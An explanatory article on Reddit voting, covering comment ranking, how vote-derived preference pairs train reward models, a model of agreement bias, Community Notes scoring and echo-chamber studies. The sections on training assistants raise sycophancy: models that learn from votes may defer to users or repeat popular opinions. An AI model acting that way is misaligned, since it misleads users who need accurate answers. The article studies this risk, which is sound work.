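# Do online voters reward agreement? Reddit votes, dissent and what AI assistants learn from them

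## How Reddit votes work and how they become training data

Reddit is an American news and discussion site, founded in 2005, where registered users post links, text and pictures and vote each other's posts and comments up or down. The votes largely determine what other people see. About 121 million people used the site each day in 2025. What they write there has become training material for artificial intelligence, and licensing deals with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, bring in roughly a tenth of Reddit's revenue. Critics of the voting system argue that it rewards comments a community already agrees with and makes the rest harder to see. If they are right, language models that learn from the votes may pick up the same preference.

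### Posts, comments and scores

Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, each with its own topic, rules and members. Their names start with "r/", as in r/science or r/worldnews. Any user can start a subreddit, and unpaid moderators, who are also users, enforce the rules. A discussion begins with a post, which may be a question, a link or a picture. Comments that respond directly to the post are called top-level comments, and those that respond to other comments are called replies. Each reply is indented under the comment it answers, so the discussion branches into threads.

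Each signed-in user can give a comment one upvote or one downvote. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and it starts at 1 because Reddit counts an upvote from the comment's author. *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (2024) therefore counts a comment as downvoted once its score falls to 0. Readers see only the net score. A score of 5 can mean four upvotes and no downvotes from other users, or 104 upvotes and 100 downvotes. According to *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018), Reddit withholds the separate counts to hinder spam bots. This makes it hard for anyone studying dissent from public data to distinguish a comment that drew few votes from one that divided voters.

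Reddit orders posts by age and net score. Mills, who examined Reddit's ranking code and voting data in a working paper taken from a thesis, notes that the formula uses the logarithm of the score. A net score of 100 therefore gives a post only twice the weight that a score of 10 does, so the first few votes matter a great deal.

Comments have followed a different rule since October 2009, when Reddit made a method named "Best" the default. It ranks comments by the share of their votes that are upvotes, but uses the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval around that share, which marks down comments with few votes. Stack Overflow's *alternate sorting orders* (2009) reprints an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, who presented the method on Reddit's blog, in which a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote can rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes. Their lower bounds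 are about 0.62 and 0.54 respectively. A comment with one upvote and no downvotes gets 0.21 and ranks near the bottom. The "Top" option, which ranks by plain score, would put the 40-to-20 comment first.

When the forum LessWrong adopted the method, a reader commenting under *new best comment sorting system* compared it to an opinion poll. The votes so far are a sample, and the formula estimates how the comment would fare if everybody voted. This puts comments that divide people at a disadvantage. A comment with 20 upvotes and no downvotes has a lower bound of 0.84, while one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes has the same net total but a lower bound of 0.54.

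Ranks also settle early. Over four days in July 2012, Mills checked 46 busy r/politics posts every 30 minutes, covering 6,652 top-level comments. Comments tended to keep roughly the rank they had when Mills first recorded them, which for half of them was within 16 minutes of being posted. However, 170 comments climbed more than 100 places and 216 fell more than 100. Mills concluded that timing affected final rank more than any other variable, including quality. That conclusion assumes that good comments are not simply posted sooner, and the data included no separate measure of quality.

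Readers rarely see comments at the bottom of a long page. When Mills gathered the data, Reddit showed at most 500 comments when a page opened, and *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) gives a default of 200. Each reply is ranked only against other replies to the same parent comment, and it moves down the page if the parent does. Reddit also hides comments below a certain score behind a link that readers have to click. According to the same paper, a single downvote may be enough to remove a comment from the default view in a large thread.

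Moderators can reduce herding, the tendency of voters to follow the score already on display, by hiding the scores of new comments for up to a day. *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) describes this setting, which was introduced in 2013.

### What a downvote is for

Reddit tells users in its rules of conduct, the "reddiquette", not to "downvote an otherwise acceptable post because you do not personally like it". *Linguistic Characterization of Divisive Topics Online* (2021) interprets this line to mean that the downvote is mainly for posts that break rules or belong in another subreddit, and adds that only some users comply. Mills found Reddit's help pages of November 2012 vague about when to use each vote. They said that "good" content deserved an upvote and "junk" a downvote, but gave little guidance on how to tell them apart.

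Many users treat the two arrows as agree and disagree buttons. Some do so even in r/unpopularopinion, a subreddit that asks its members to reward opinions for being unpopular. Among the members interviewed for *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019), one did not know about the rule, and another knew it but still would not downvote a popular opinion. Whenever a post did well enough to appear on r/all, a list drawn from the whole site, outsiders voted for what they agreed with, as they did in other subreddits. A few interviews cannot establish how common the habit is across Reddit, but they show that it persists despite an explicit instruction against it.

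A downvote also expresses only one community's judgement. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* stresses that a comment voted down in one subreddit is poor by that subreddit's standards. People elsewhere might find nothing wrong with it. Some downvotes come from outside the community, when users of a hostile subreddit arrive as a group, or "brigade", to vote things down.

Downvotes also lower the author's karma, the running total of votes that Reddit attaches to each account. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), a study of gun debates on Reddit, argues that fear of this backlash keeps people from speaking up among those they disagree with. It also cites earlier work for the claim that downvotes speed up the formation of echo chambers, where people mostly meet views like their own. The suspected mechanism on Reddit starts when members downvote a dissenting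 comment, meaning one whose stance differs from that of most voters there. Sorting and collapsing then move the comment out of view, and its author posts less or leaves, which makes the next round of voters a little more uniform.

### From votes to a trained assistant

Developers train chat assistants partly on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, with one labelled as preferred. The label often comes from a hired annotator who has read both. Reddit is a cheaper source, since a question with a dozen scored answers already contains many comparisons. Pairs labelled using community vote totals are vote-derived preferences, and one public collection, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, holds 385,000 of them.

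To make such a pair, a dataset builder uses a post that asks a question as the prompt and compares the scores of two top-level comments. Earlier comments have had longer to collect votes, so the builder keeps a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later. Suppose one answer was posted at nine o'clock and has a score of 40, a second was posted at ten and has 90, and a third was posted at eleven and has 15. The ten o'clock answer outscored the nine o'clock answer despite having less time to collect votes, so that pair goes into the dataset with the ten o'clock answer as the preferred one. The builder discards both pairs that include the eleven o'clock answer, because its low score may only reflect its late arrival.

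This corrects for the head start, but not for why people voted as they did. New collections of this kind will also be harder to assemble outside Reddit, because researchers have relied on its public programming interface for the scores. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, quotes a staff announcement that the remaining public access will end in March 2027.

With the pairs in hand, developers fit a reward model: a model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. The usual formula for the fitting goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who worked on ranking from paired comparisons in the 1950s:

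$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the preferred response, *y_l* the other response, and *r* the reward that the model assigns. The symbol σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts the losing response's reward from the winning one's, converts the difference into a probability that people prefer the winner, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability. If both responses get the same reward, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss drops to 0.13 if the winner's reward is 2 higher than the loser's, and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average loss over all the pairs.

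The formula includes neither the margin of victory nor the voters' motives. An answer that won by 90 to 40 counts as much as one that won by 41 to 40, unless the builder has filtered out close results. The model can lower its loss by using any trait of the text that helps predict the winner, whether that is a clear explanation or an opinion the subreddit shares.

The assistant then responds to many prompts, the reward model scores the responses automatically, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the original assistant, because otherwise training can drift towards strange, badly written text that still scores well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and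 trains the assistant directly on the pairs of responses. It raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one, measured against a frozen copy of the original assistant. The loss has the same Bradley-Terry form, with that change in relative probability replacing the reward.

### Quality, the crowd and the asker

A Reddit comment may score well because it is good (for example, accurate or useful to someone with the same problem), because voters share its opinion, or because it pleases the person who wrote the post. The poster's approval has little direct effect on the score, since the poster has only one vote. Audience agreement means agreement with the majority of people who read and vote, rather than with the poster.

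An invented thread shows how agreeing with the person asking can differ from agreeing with the subreddit. In a subreddit for people who live without a car, someone writes that the bus to work takes 70 minutes each way and that they have decided to buy a small used car, and asks whether this is sensible. One comment agrees that a car is reasonable for such a commute and ends with a score of −12. Another warns that the car will use up the asker's savings, recommends an electric bicycle or a flat nearer to work, and ends at 140. A third compares the yearly cost of a used car with the hours saved, leaves the decision to the asker, and ends at 9. The comment that agrees with the asker scores lowest, the one that contradicts the asker but fits the subreddit's views scores highest, and hardly anybody votes on what is arguably the most useful answer. In a subreddit for car enthusiasts, the first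 comment might well score highest, and nobody could tell from the scores whether voters had rewarded agreement with the asker or with the subreddit.

Mills found a real case of this kind in r/politics in July 2012. The post asked who else wanted Obama to win just to see conservatives lose their tempers. It got enough upvotes to reach Reddit's front page, yet none of the ten top-ranked comments echoed it, and most were sharply critical. Mills suggests that quick voters may have upvoted the post because of its title, while a partly different and more patient group voted on the comments.

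AI researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to affirm the user's views or self-image when the case calls for correction or a neutral answer. An assistant's user is in the asker's position, so a model that learned from the car-free thread would learn to prefer the reply that contradicts the user, which is not sycophancy. But a private chat has no onlookers, so the user is both asker and audience. A model that learned to please the audience might therefore defer to the user, or it might repeat opinions popular on Reddit, whoever is asking.

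The two questions are therefore whether voters reward comments for agreeing with them, beyond any difference in quality, and whether models trained on those votes learn to tell an audience what it already believes.

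## A simple model of how agreement enters a score

Suppose a reader's vote depends on how good a comment is and on whether the reader shares its stance. Let *q* be the comment's quality, defined as the average net vote it would get if stance made no difference. Let *a* be the amount that agreement adds to the average vote and disagreement takes away. Readers who share the comment's stance give it *q* + *a* on average, and readers who don't share it give *q* − *a*. Readers who don't vote count as 0, so an average of 0.15 might mean that out of 100 readers, 20 vote up, 5 vote down and 75 don't vote.

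Now let *p* be the share of voters who hold the majority view. A comment that expresses this view gets an average vote of

$$p(q+a) + (1-p)(q-a) = q + a(2p-1)$$

For a dissenting comment the two groups swap places, and the average is *q* − *a*(2*p* − 1). If the agreeing comment has quality *q_A* and the dissenting one *q_D*, dissent scores higher only when

$$q_D - q_A > 2a(2p-1)$$

When the audience is evenly split, the right-hand side is zero and the better comment wins. A dissenting comment needs a lead of 2*a* if the audience is unanimous. The ranking doesn't depend on whether voters reward agreement or punish disagreement. If agreement adds *b* and disagreement subtracts *c*, the required lead is (*b* + *c*)(2*p* − 1), so only the sum of *b* and *c* matters.

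### A worked example

These numbers are invented. A thread has 1,000 voters, 80 per cent of whom hold the majority view (*p* = 0.8), and agreement is worth a tenth of a vote (*a* = 0.10). One comment sides with the majority and has a quality of 0.05. Another dissents and has a higher quality of 0.12.

The 800 majority voters give the agreeing comment 0.15 each, or 120, and the other 200 give it −0.05 each, or −10, for a total of 110. The dissenting comment gets 0.02 from each majority voter, or 16, and 0.22 from each of the others, or 44, for a total of 60. The dissenting comment needed a quality lead of 0.12 to tie and had only 0.07. If the agreeing comment also appeared later in the thread, a dataset builder would record it as the preferred response despite its lower quality.

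The same two comments do differently in front of other audiences:

| Share holding the majority view | Agreeing comment (*q* = 0.05) | Dissenting comment (*q* = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 120 |
| 60% | 70 | 100 |
| 67.5% | 85 | 85 |
| 80% | 110 | 60 |
| 95% | 140 | 30 |

The dissenting comment can lose without being voted down. With an 80 per cent majority, even the voters who disagree with it give it slightly more upvotes than downvotes. Its score would probably fall below the starting point only if its quality were less than 0.06. A shortage of negative scores is therefore weak evidence against a preference for agreement. Low scores are rare on Reddit. According to *Talking to the crowd* (2015), only 5 per cent of comments had less than one point, while slightly more than half had exactly one, from the author's own vote.

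Most comments attract far fewer than 1,000 voters, so luck affects their scores more than quality or stance does. If a quarter of the voters in the example click an arrow, independently of one another, the agreeing comment scores higher about 99 times in 100. With only 20 voters, the expected gap is a single vote, and the agreeing comment scores higher only slightly more than half the time. Over thousands of pairs, though, luck averages out and the tilt towards agreement remains, so a reward model could still learn that tilt.

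The share *p* covers only voters, who may differ from the membership as a whole. If half of the 200 dissenters stop visiting, *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.89, and the lead that a dissenting comment needs rises from 0.12 to about 0.16. Critics who blame voting for echo chambers have this feedback in mind. The model leaves out herding, which would magnify an early lead, and assumes every dispute has two sides.

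### Why totals cannot separate quality from agreement

The totals of 110 and 60 are not enough to work out *a*, because different values of *a* can produce the same scores. Stance might have had no effect, with the agreeing comment at a quality of 0.11 and the dissenting one at 0.06, in which case voters gave the better comment the higher score. Or agreement might have been worth 0.20, twice as much as in the example, with qualities of −0.01 and 0.18.

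Collecting more comments does not solve the problem, because the quality of each new comment is also unknown. Suppose a researcher sorts thousands of comments by stance and finds that the agreeing ones score 50 points higher on average. That gap combines the voters' preference for agreement with any difference in quality between the two groups. The preference will look larger than it is if dissenters are often newcomers who ignore the subreddit's conventions, or people who came to quarrel. It will look smaller than it is if dissenters write more carefully because they expect a hostile reception.

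Separate counts of upvotes and downvotes would not show why readers disagreed about a post. Reddit estimates the percentage of a post's votes that are upvotes, though it does not provide the true number of votes. *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019) uses this percentage to measure how far a post divided a community. But the percentage can be the same whether readers divided over the post's stance, tone or relevance.

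Researchers can isolate *a* by showing the same comment to audiences with different majorities. If both audiences would judge the comment's quality alike, quality cancels out of the comparison. In the example, the agreeing comment averages 0.11 where 80 per cent of voters share its view and 0.05 where 50 per cent do. In the model, that difference of 0.06 equals 2*a* × (0.8 − 0.5), so *a* = 0.10. Researchers could also write two versions of a comment that differ only in the side they take, and show them to readers at random.

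Individual voting records would give another way to find *a*, but Reddit does not publish them. If we knew each person's vote and position, we could compare the two camps' average votes on a single comment. For the agreeing comment, these averages are 0.15 and −0.05, and the difference of 0.20 is 2*a*.

### How Community Notes uses individual ratings

The social network X does publish them for Community Notes, its fact-checking programme. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and others rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The programme began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Company researchers Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues explained its method in *Birdwatch* (2022). They faced the same problem as in the simple model, that people may rate a note as helpful because it fits what they already believe.

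The method predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The term μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and *i_u* is the leniency of this user. The note's intercept, *i_n*, is the extra approval the note gets from raters whatever their viewpoint. The last two symbols are viewpoint factors, one for the user and one for the note, and each can be positive or negative. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs.

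A computer adjusts all the terms until the predictions fit the ratings, without anyone labeling the raters as left-wing or right-wing. Users who rate the same notes alike end up with similar factors. Which side gets the positive numbers is arbitrary.

The simple model is a special case of this formula. If each voter has a factor of 1 or −1 according to stance, and each comment has a factor of *a* or −*a*, the predicted vote is *q* + *a* or *q* − *a*, with *q* in place of the note's intercept. A Reddit total includes the viewpoint term for everyone who voted, and in a lopsided audience these terms don't cancel out. Community Notes estimates the term for each rating and subtracts it. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, call the remainder, after also removing the rater's usual leniency, the "de-ideologised rating". A note's estimated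 quality is roughly the average of these remainders. In the invented thread, the agreeing comment averages 0.15 among majority voters and −0.05 among the others. Subtracting the viewpoint term, which is 0.10 for the majority and −0.10 for the others, leaves the comment's quality of 0.05 in both groups.

Approval from only one side creates an ambiguity. If ten people with the same viewpoint rate a note as helpful and nobody else rates it, a high intercept would explain their ratings as well as a high viewpoint factor. The method settles the matter by penalising large values while it fits the terms:

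$$\text{cost} = \text{squared prediction errors} + \lambda_i \times \text{squared intercepts} + \lambda_f \times \text{squared factors}$$

The intercepts are μ, *i_u* and *i_n*, and the computer looks for the values that make the total cost as small as possible.

Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty on intercepts, λ_i, at 0.15 and the penalty on factors, λ_f, at 0.03. Explaining a rating by viewpoint therefore incurs a smaller penalty than explaining it by the note's general appeal.

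Suppose all ten raters have a factor of 1 and the other terms predict a rating of 0.5, leaving another 0.5 to explain. The note's factor then accounts for five times as much of it as the intercept does, about 0.42 against 0.08. If five of the raters had a factor of −1 instead, the note's factor would be useless, because any value that improved the predictions for one side would worsen them for the other. The intercept would then account for most of the 0.5. A note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to count as helpful, so only the note with support from both sides would pass.

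Outsiders can repeat this calculation because X gives free access to the notes, the ratings and data on who has enrolled, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions. Goyal and colleagues used 45 million ratings by about 412,000 people from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election. To apply the method to Reddit, a researcher would need to know how the same voters had voted on many comments. Even those records would not be enough in a subreddit where nearly everyone shares a view. The voters would have much the same factor, like the ten like-minded raters, and only votes from people with other views could show whether a comment appealed for reasons other than its stance.

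The method also has to identify careless raters from the data, and this step can again reward agreement. The original method discarded people whose early ratings matched the eventual label less than 66 per cent of the time, which gives contributors a reason to rate as they expect others to. Goyal and colleagues considered giving more weight to raters whose behaviour is predictable, but found that this favoured the most extreme partisans, whose viewpoint alone predicts their ratings well. They instead weight people by how closely their ratings track a note's estimated quality after removing the effect of viewpoint. With this change, the method needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy here means closeness to the estimate from a fuller set of ratings, because there is no agreed list of good notes.

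### Broad approval and truth

People with different viewpoints may approve of a note because it is inoffensive, so a bland note may beat a true one that one side dislikes. In another invented case, an accurate correction wins approval from 95 per cent of one side and 25 per cent of the other, while a bland note that claims very little wins 70 per cent of both. If the two sides count equally, the bland note leads by 70 to 60. If the side that favours the correction makes up 80 per cent of the raters, a plain count puts the correction ahead by 81 to 70, so adjusting for viewpoint can do harm when the majority is right.

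An early member of Birdwatch, writing anonymously in *What do I think about Twitter/X Community Notes?*, recalls that top contributors worried most about the rule that a note needs helpful ratings from people with a "diversity of perspectives".

The best evidence against the objection comes from an experiment by Wojcik and colleagues. In December 2021 they surveyed 7,387 Twitter users, showing some a potentially misleading tweet alone and others one with a note. Notes chosen by the new method made people 41 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet's claim. Notes chosen by an older rule, which required at least 84 per cent of ratings to be "helpful", made them 22 per cent less likely to agree. If the new method had simply picked the blandest notes, its notes should have changed fewer minds than those chosen by the old rule.

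The 41 per cent figure may overstate the method's effect, because the team used the same survey to choose among several algorithms. In a new survey of 15,935 users in April 2022, the reduction was 26 per cent, but there were no notes chosen by the old rule for comparison. Changing minds also doesn't show that a note is right, since a persuasive but mistaken note could do the same.

Accurate notes can also lose approval. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that refuted a baseless claim that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. The note earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The account that made the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost its status. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, although other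 ratings may have contributed.

### LessWrong's separate vote on agreement

A site can also ask voters about quality and agreement separately, rather than infer their viewpoints from thousands of ratings. LessWrong tested new kinds of vote in threads such as *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022), and in June 2022 it added an agree/disagree vote to all new comment threads. The ordinary vote still determines a comment's karma and its place on the page. The agreement total appears next to the karma and affects neither the ranking nor the author's standing. Readers can therefore upvote a comment for its argument and still record that they disagree with its conclusion. If they kept the two judgements completely separate, the comments in the invented thread would have karma of 50 and 120, however many voters disagreed with the better one.

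LessWrong has a separate vote for agreement, but its ordinary vote is meant to capture a reader's overall feeling about a comment, which can include agreement. One of the site's developers later judged that the extra vote had helped a little to distinguish groupthink but had not fully isolated it. The developer thought people's natural first reaction to a comment combines agreement with everything else they think of it.

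Some users thought agreement belonged in the ranking anyway. One argued that, other things being equal, people have good reason to recommend a comment more if they believe it is true. This is a fair point about a thread that asks a factual question, provided the voters know the subject, because their agreement is then evidence of which answer is correct. The argument is weaker where most voters made up their minds on an issue long before they read the comment.

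The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, adopted the same system about two months after LessWrong. A user who compared the totals from the first few months found a strong relationship between karma and agreement. Readers of the analysis disagreed about why. People may overrate comments they agree with, but they may also tend to agree with true statements, which are better contributions on average.

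Comments with more readers collect more votes of both kinds. If every comment earned 0.1 karma and 0.1 agreement per reader, one with 50 readers would get 5 of each and one with 1,000 would get 100 of each. The totals would rise together perfectly even if no voter let agreement influence the karma vote. Experienced users can also cast stronger votes, so neither total is a headcount. A better test of whether agreement influences karma would compare each person's two votes on each comment.

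Some comments get high agreement and low karma, which shows that voters sometimes use the two scales differently. One reader noticed that the comments with the most agreement were all defences against criticism, mostly of the movement's leaders or their decisions. On a site with a single vote, much of that support could have gone into the score. Reddit's arrows record only one judgement per voter, so later analysis can't recover how those voters would have answered a separate question about agreement.

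## What comment records show: who replies to whom, and whose comments score well

Public archives of Reddit comments record who replied to whom and each comment's net score, but not who voted. Researchers have used these archives to ask whether people with opposing views talk to each other, and how well each side's comments score. The two questions need separate answers, because a subreddit can be full of arguments between opponents while voters push one side's comments to the top of the page and the other side's to the bottom.

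### Trump and Clinton supporters on r/politics

De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini (2021), in *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit*, found this combination in r/politics, the largest political subreddit, in 2016, a US presidential election year. They counted anyone who had posted in r/The_Donald, whose rules admitted only Trump supporters, as a Trump supporter, and anyone who had posted in r/hillaryclinton or r/HillaryForAmerica as a Clinton supporter. Of these people, 31,218 also wrote in r/politics, including 27,012 Trump supporters and 4,206 Clinton supporters. They sent each other 716,765 replies, including comments on each other's posts.

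Half of the replies went to the opposing camp. The share expected by chance depends on how many replies each camp writes and receives, so the researchers compared the real network with a random one. They kept the number of replies that each person wrote and received, but shuffled who had replied to whom. Clinton supporters were 13 per cent of the group but wrote about 35 per cent of the replies, and Trump supporters received about 65 per cent. Shuffling therefore sends roughly 0.35 × 0.65, or 23 per cent, of all replies from Clinton supporters to Trump supporters, and about the same share the other way.

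| Reply | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporter to Trump supporter | 40% | 43% |
| Trump supporter to Clinton supporter | 25% | 22.5% |
| Clinton supporter to Trump supporter | 25% | 22.5% |
| Clinton supporter to Clinton supporter | 10% | 12% |

Supporters of different candidates replied to each other somewhat more often than expected by chance, and supporters of the same candidate somewhat less often. The odds of a reply were about a fifth higher between opponents (odds ratio 1.195), and the ratio was still 1.165 after the researchers accounted for how well each person's comments usually scored. The tendency was stronger among Clinton supporters, who sent 72 per cent of their replies to Trump supporters, against an expected 66 per cent.

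Both Clinton and Trump supporters replied more negatively to the other camp than to their own. A program rated the sentiment of each reply from −1 to 1, and Clinton supporters averaged 0.058 when they replied to each other and 0.011 when they replied to Trump supporters.

Clinton supporters' comments in r/politics had much higher average scores than Trump supporters' comments, even though Trump supporters outnumbered them more than six to one among the people studied. De Francisci Morales and colleagues plot the two distributions but don't state the size of the gap. They take the gap as a sign of a "liberal bias" there. The six-to-one ratio doesn't contradict them, because people who post in a candidate's own subreddit are only a small part of the audience that votes on comments. But they infer the voters' politics from the scores, which assumes that voters reward agreement. Testing that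 assumption requires other evidence of the audience's politics.

### The echo-chamber dispute

Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021), in *The echo chamber effect on social media*, compared Reddit with Facebook, Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated network whose users lean right. On Reddit, they estimated each person's leaning from the news sites that person linked to, a measure that doesn't depend on votes. On Facebook and Twitter, people mostly interacted with others who leaned the same way. In r/politics, the researchers found a single large cluster to the left of centre. If most people voting on comments there also leaned left, audience agreement would explain why Clinton supporters scored higher.

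The same team simulated how a piece of information would spread through each network, much as epidemiologists model a disease. On Facebook and Twitter, a message mostly reached people who shared the sender's leaning. On Reddit, the sender's leaning made no difference to who received it. This could mean that Reddit has no echo chambers or, as Cinelli and colleagues suggest, that they were observing "the dynamic inside a single echo chamber".

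The second possibility matters for votes because, in the simple model, dissenting comments would score worst in a subreddit where nearly all voters share a view. A map of replies would still show that subreddit as well mixed, because it has no separate camps.

Opponents also met in r/news, a more general subreddit. *Evidence of Demographic rather than Ideological Segregation in News Discussion on Reddit* (Monti, Starnini and colleagues, 2023) examined replies among 21,000 to 34,000 active users in each year from 2016 to 2020. Left-leaning and right-leaning users replied to each other more than chance predicts and to their own side less, even after the researchers accounted for the news topics each group preferred. Users did tend to reply to others of similar age and income, although Reddit profiles show neither. The preference for political opponents weakened towards 2020, the year Reddit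 banned r/The_Donald.

Studies of many subreddits give a less mixed picture. *Non-Polar Opposites* (Efstratiou, Blackburn and colleagues, 2022) analysed 421 million comments from 918 political subreddits, which it grouped into 16 communities by shared users. People commented mainly in their home community but also made a fair number of comments elsewhere. *Echo Tunnels* (Mok, Inzlicht and Anderson, 2023) tracked 8.5 million news links posted up to June 2021. Right-leaning news appeared disproportionately in right-leaning subreddits, but a few extremely partisan subreddits accounted for most of the segregation.

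These results are compatible because Reddit users choose which subreddits to read. Some choose subreddits where almost everybody agrees with them, while the biggest general subreddits attract people from both sides, who argue with each other. Whether researchers find an echo chamber therefore depends on which subreddits they examine. Neither kind of study measures how people vote on dissenting comments.

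Recent work has not settled the dispute. *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that people who share a main subreddit tend to discuss similar topics across the site, but that people with similar interests do not always behave similarly. *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (2026) concludes that strong ties between users reinforce echo chambers, while reply-based discussions allow more contact between opponents.

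*Brexit Means Brexit* (Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues, 2026) covered 871,955 posts and comments from November 2015 to February 2021 on r/Brexit, a subreddit about Britain's departure from the European Union. Nearly 40 per cent of interactions were between like-minded people, and exchanges between supporters and opponents of Brexit were rare. But the subreddit had an anti-Brexit majority, so many replies would have connected like-minded people even if everyone had replied at random. The 40 per cent figure is therefore not comparable with the r/politics result, which measures departures from chance.

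The r/Brexit data also help test whether echo chambers form because dissenters leave. The researchers divided the debate into 27 periods, and about 70 per cent of users appeared in only one. After controlling for how much people had commented and with how many others, they found that the strength of a person's leaning made no significant difference to whether that person returned. This suggests that most people leave for reasons unrelated to how strongly they lean. Members of the pro-Brexit minority could still have left more readily than equally committed members of the majority.

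Contact with an opponent does not reliably draw people into the other side's subreddits. Xia, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated or Segregated?*, followed r/news users for 30 days after their first reply, in each year from 2014 to 2018. A reply from an opponent was not significantly associated with more activity in the opposing party's subreddits, unless the person had already been replying to someone else. Replies from opponents and from allies were both associated with more activity in the person's own party's subreddits, perhaps because people post more after somebody responds.

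### Members who seek out opposing views

Efstratiou (2024), in *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards*, tested whether members of political subreddits get lower scores there if they also post in r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The study used 48.2 million comments from July 2016 to December 2019 in r/ChapoTrapHouse (far left), r/SandersForPresident (moderate left), r/Conservative (moderate right) and r/The_Donald (far right).

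People who post in r/ChangeMyView might differ from other members of their home subreddit in many ways, such as being more active. Efstratiou therefore paired each of them with the most similar member of the same home subreddit who had never posted in r/ChangeMyView. Similarity depended on seven features. Six came from measuring three things in both the study period and an earlier period: the number of comments a person made in political subreddits, the share of those comments made in the home subreddit, and the number of political subreddits used. The seventh was the date of the person's first comment. After matching, the two groups were close on every feature.

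The r/ChangeMyView users had lower average scores than matched members in all four home subreddits. Efstratiou reports gaps of 2.53 to 19.22 per cent, dividing each difference by the midpoint of the two means. As a share of the matched members' mean, which the table below uses, the gaps are 2.5 to 17.5 per cent. The last column, calculated from the study's rank data, gives the chance that a random matched member has a higher average score than a random r/ChangeMyView user.

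| Home subreddit | Mean score, r/ChangeMyView users | Mean score, matched members | Gap in means | Gap in medians | Chance that the matched member scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChapoTrapHouse | 12.25 | 13.29 | 7.8% | 12.4% | 54% |
| r/SandersForPresident | 8.42 | 10.21 | 17.5% | 11.7% | 53% |
| r/Conservative | 9.38 | 9.62 | 2.5% | 4.8% | 51% |
| r/The_Donald | 6.54 | 7.54 | 13.3% | 4.9% | 52% |

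The figures in the last column are all close to 50 per cent, which is what they would be if posting in r/ChangeMyView made no difference, so the two groups overlap almost completely. Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the values, was below 0.2 in every comparison, and researchers usually call effects of that size very small. With thousands of people in each group, even these small differences were statistically significant in three of the subreddits. In r/Conservative, the main tests of the raw scores found no significant difference, but a test on the logarithms of the scores and a regression that included the matching features did.

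The means differ by up to 17.5 per cent even though the groups overlap heavily. Efstratiou suggests that ordinary comments by the two groups do about equally well, but members who stay out of r/ChangeMyView write more of the comments with very high scores. A single comment with a score of 2,000 adds 10 points to the average of someone who has written 200 comments. Voters also see such comments first and keep adding to their totals, so these comments matter out of proportion to their number.

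The medians give a rough check on this explanation, because a few enormous scores barely affect them. In r/The_Donald the gap falls from 13.3 per cent in the means to 4.9 per cent in the medians. It also shrinks in r/SandersForPresident, though by less. In r/ChapoTrapHouse and r/Conservative, the gap is larger in the medians than in the means. Top-scoring comments probably account for much of the difference in r/The_Donald, but they cannot fully explain the gaps in the left-wing subreddits.

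It is also unclear whether dissent explains much of the gap. Efstratiou checked that r/ChangeMyView users were less partisan by rating the news sites they linked to from −2 (very left) to 2 (very right). In r/SandersForPresident, the r/ChangeMyView users averaged −0.73 and the matched members −0.78, which is almost the same, yet this subreddit had the largest gap in mean scores. In r/Conservative the averages were −0.27 and −0.01, a difference five times as large, but the gap in scores was close to zero. If voters were punishing people for straying from the subreddit's politics, the gap in scores should be larger in r/Conservative than in r/SandersForPresident. The pattern gives little support to that explanation, though links are a crude measure and there are only four subreddits to compare.

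Rizoiu and colleagues cite Efstratiou's study as showing that home communities "penalise" such users with fewer upvotes. Efstratiou draws the milder conclusion that the communities accept these members but reward them less. The members' average scores were well above the starting score of 1 everywhere.

### Defectors, extreme comments and downvotes

Efstratiou also summarises two studies of communities with strong shared beliefs. Phadke, Samory and Mitra studied people who eventually left communities devoted to QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a secret cabal opposed to Donald Trump. As these people got closer to leaving, their dissenting comments began to receive lower net scores. This is more direct evidence of how voters treat dissent than a comparison between different people, because a person's writing ability is unlikely to drop sharply in the months before they leave. Their tone may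 well have changed, though. Someone losing faith in a group may become sarcastic or bitter, and voters could be reacting to that as well as to the dissent.

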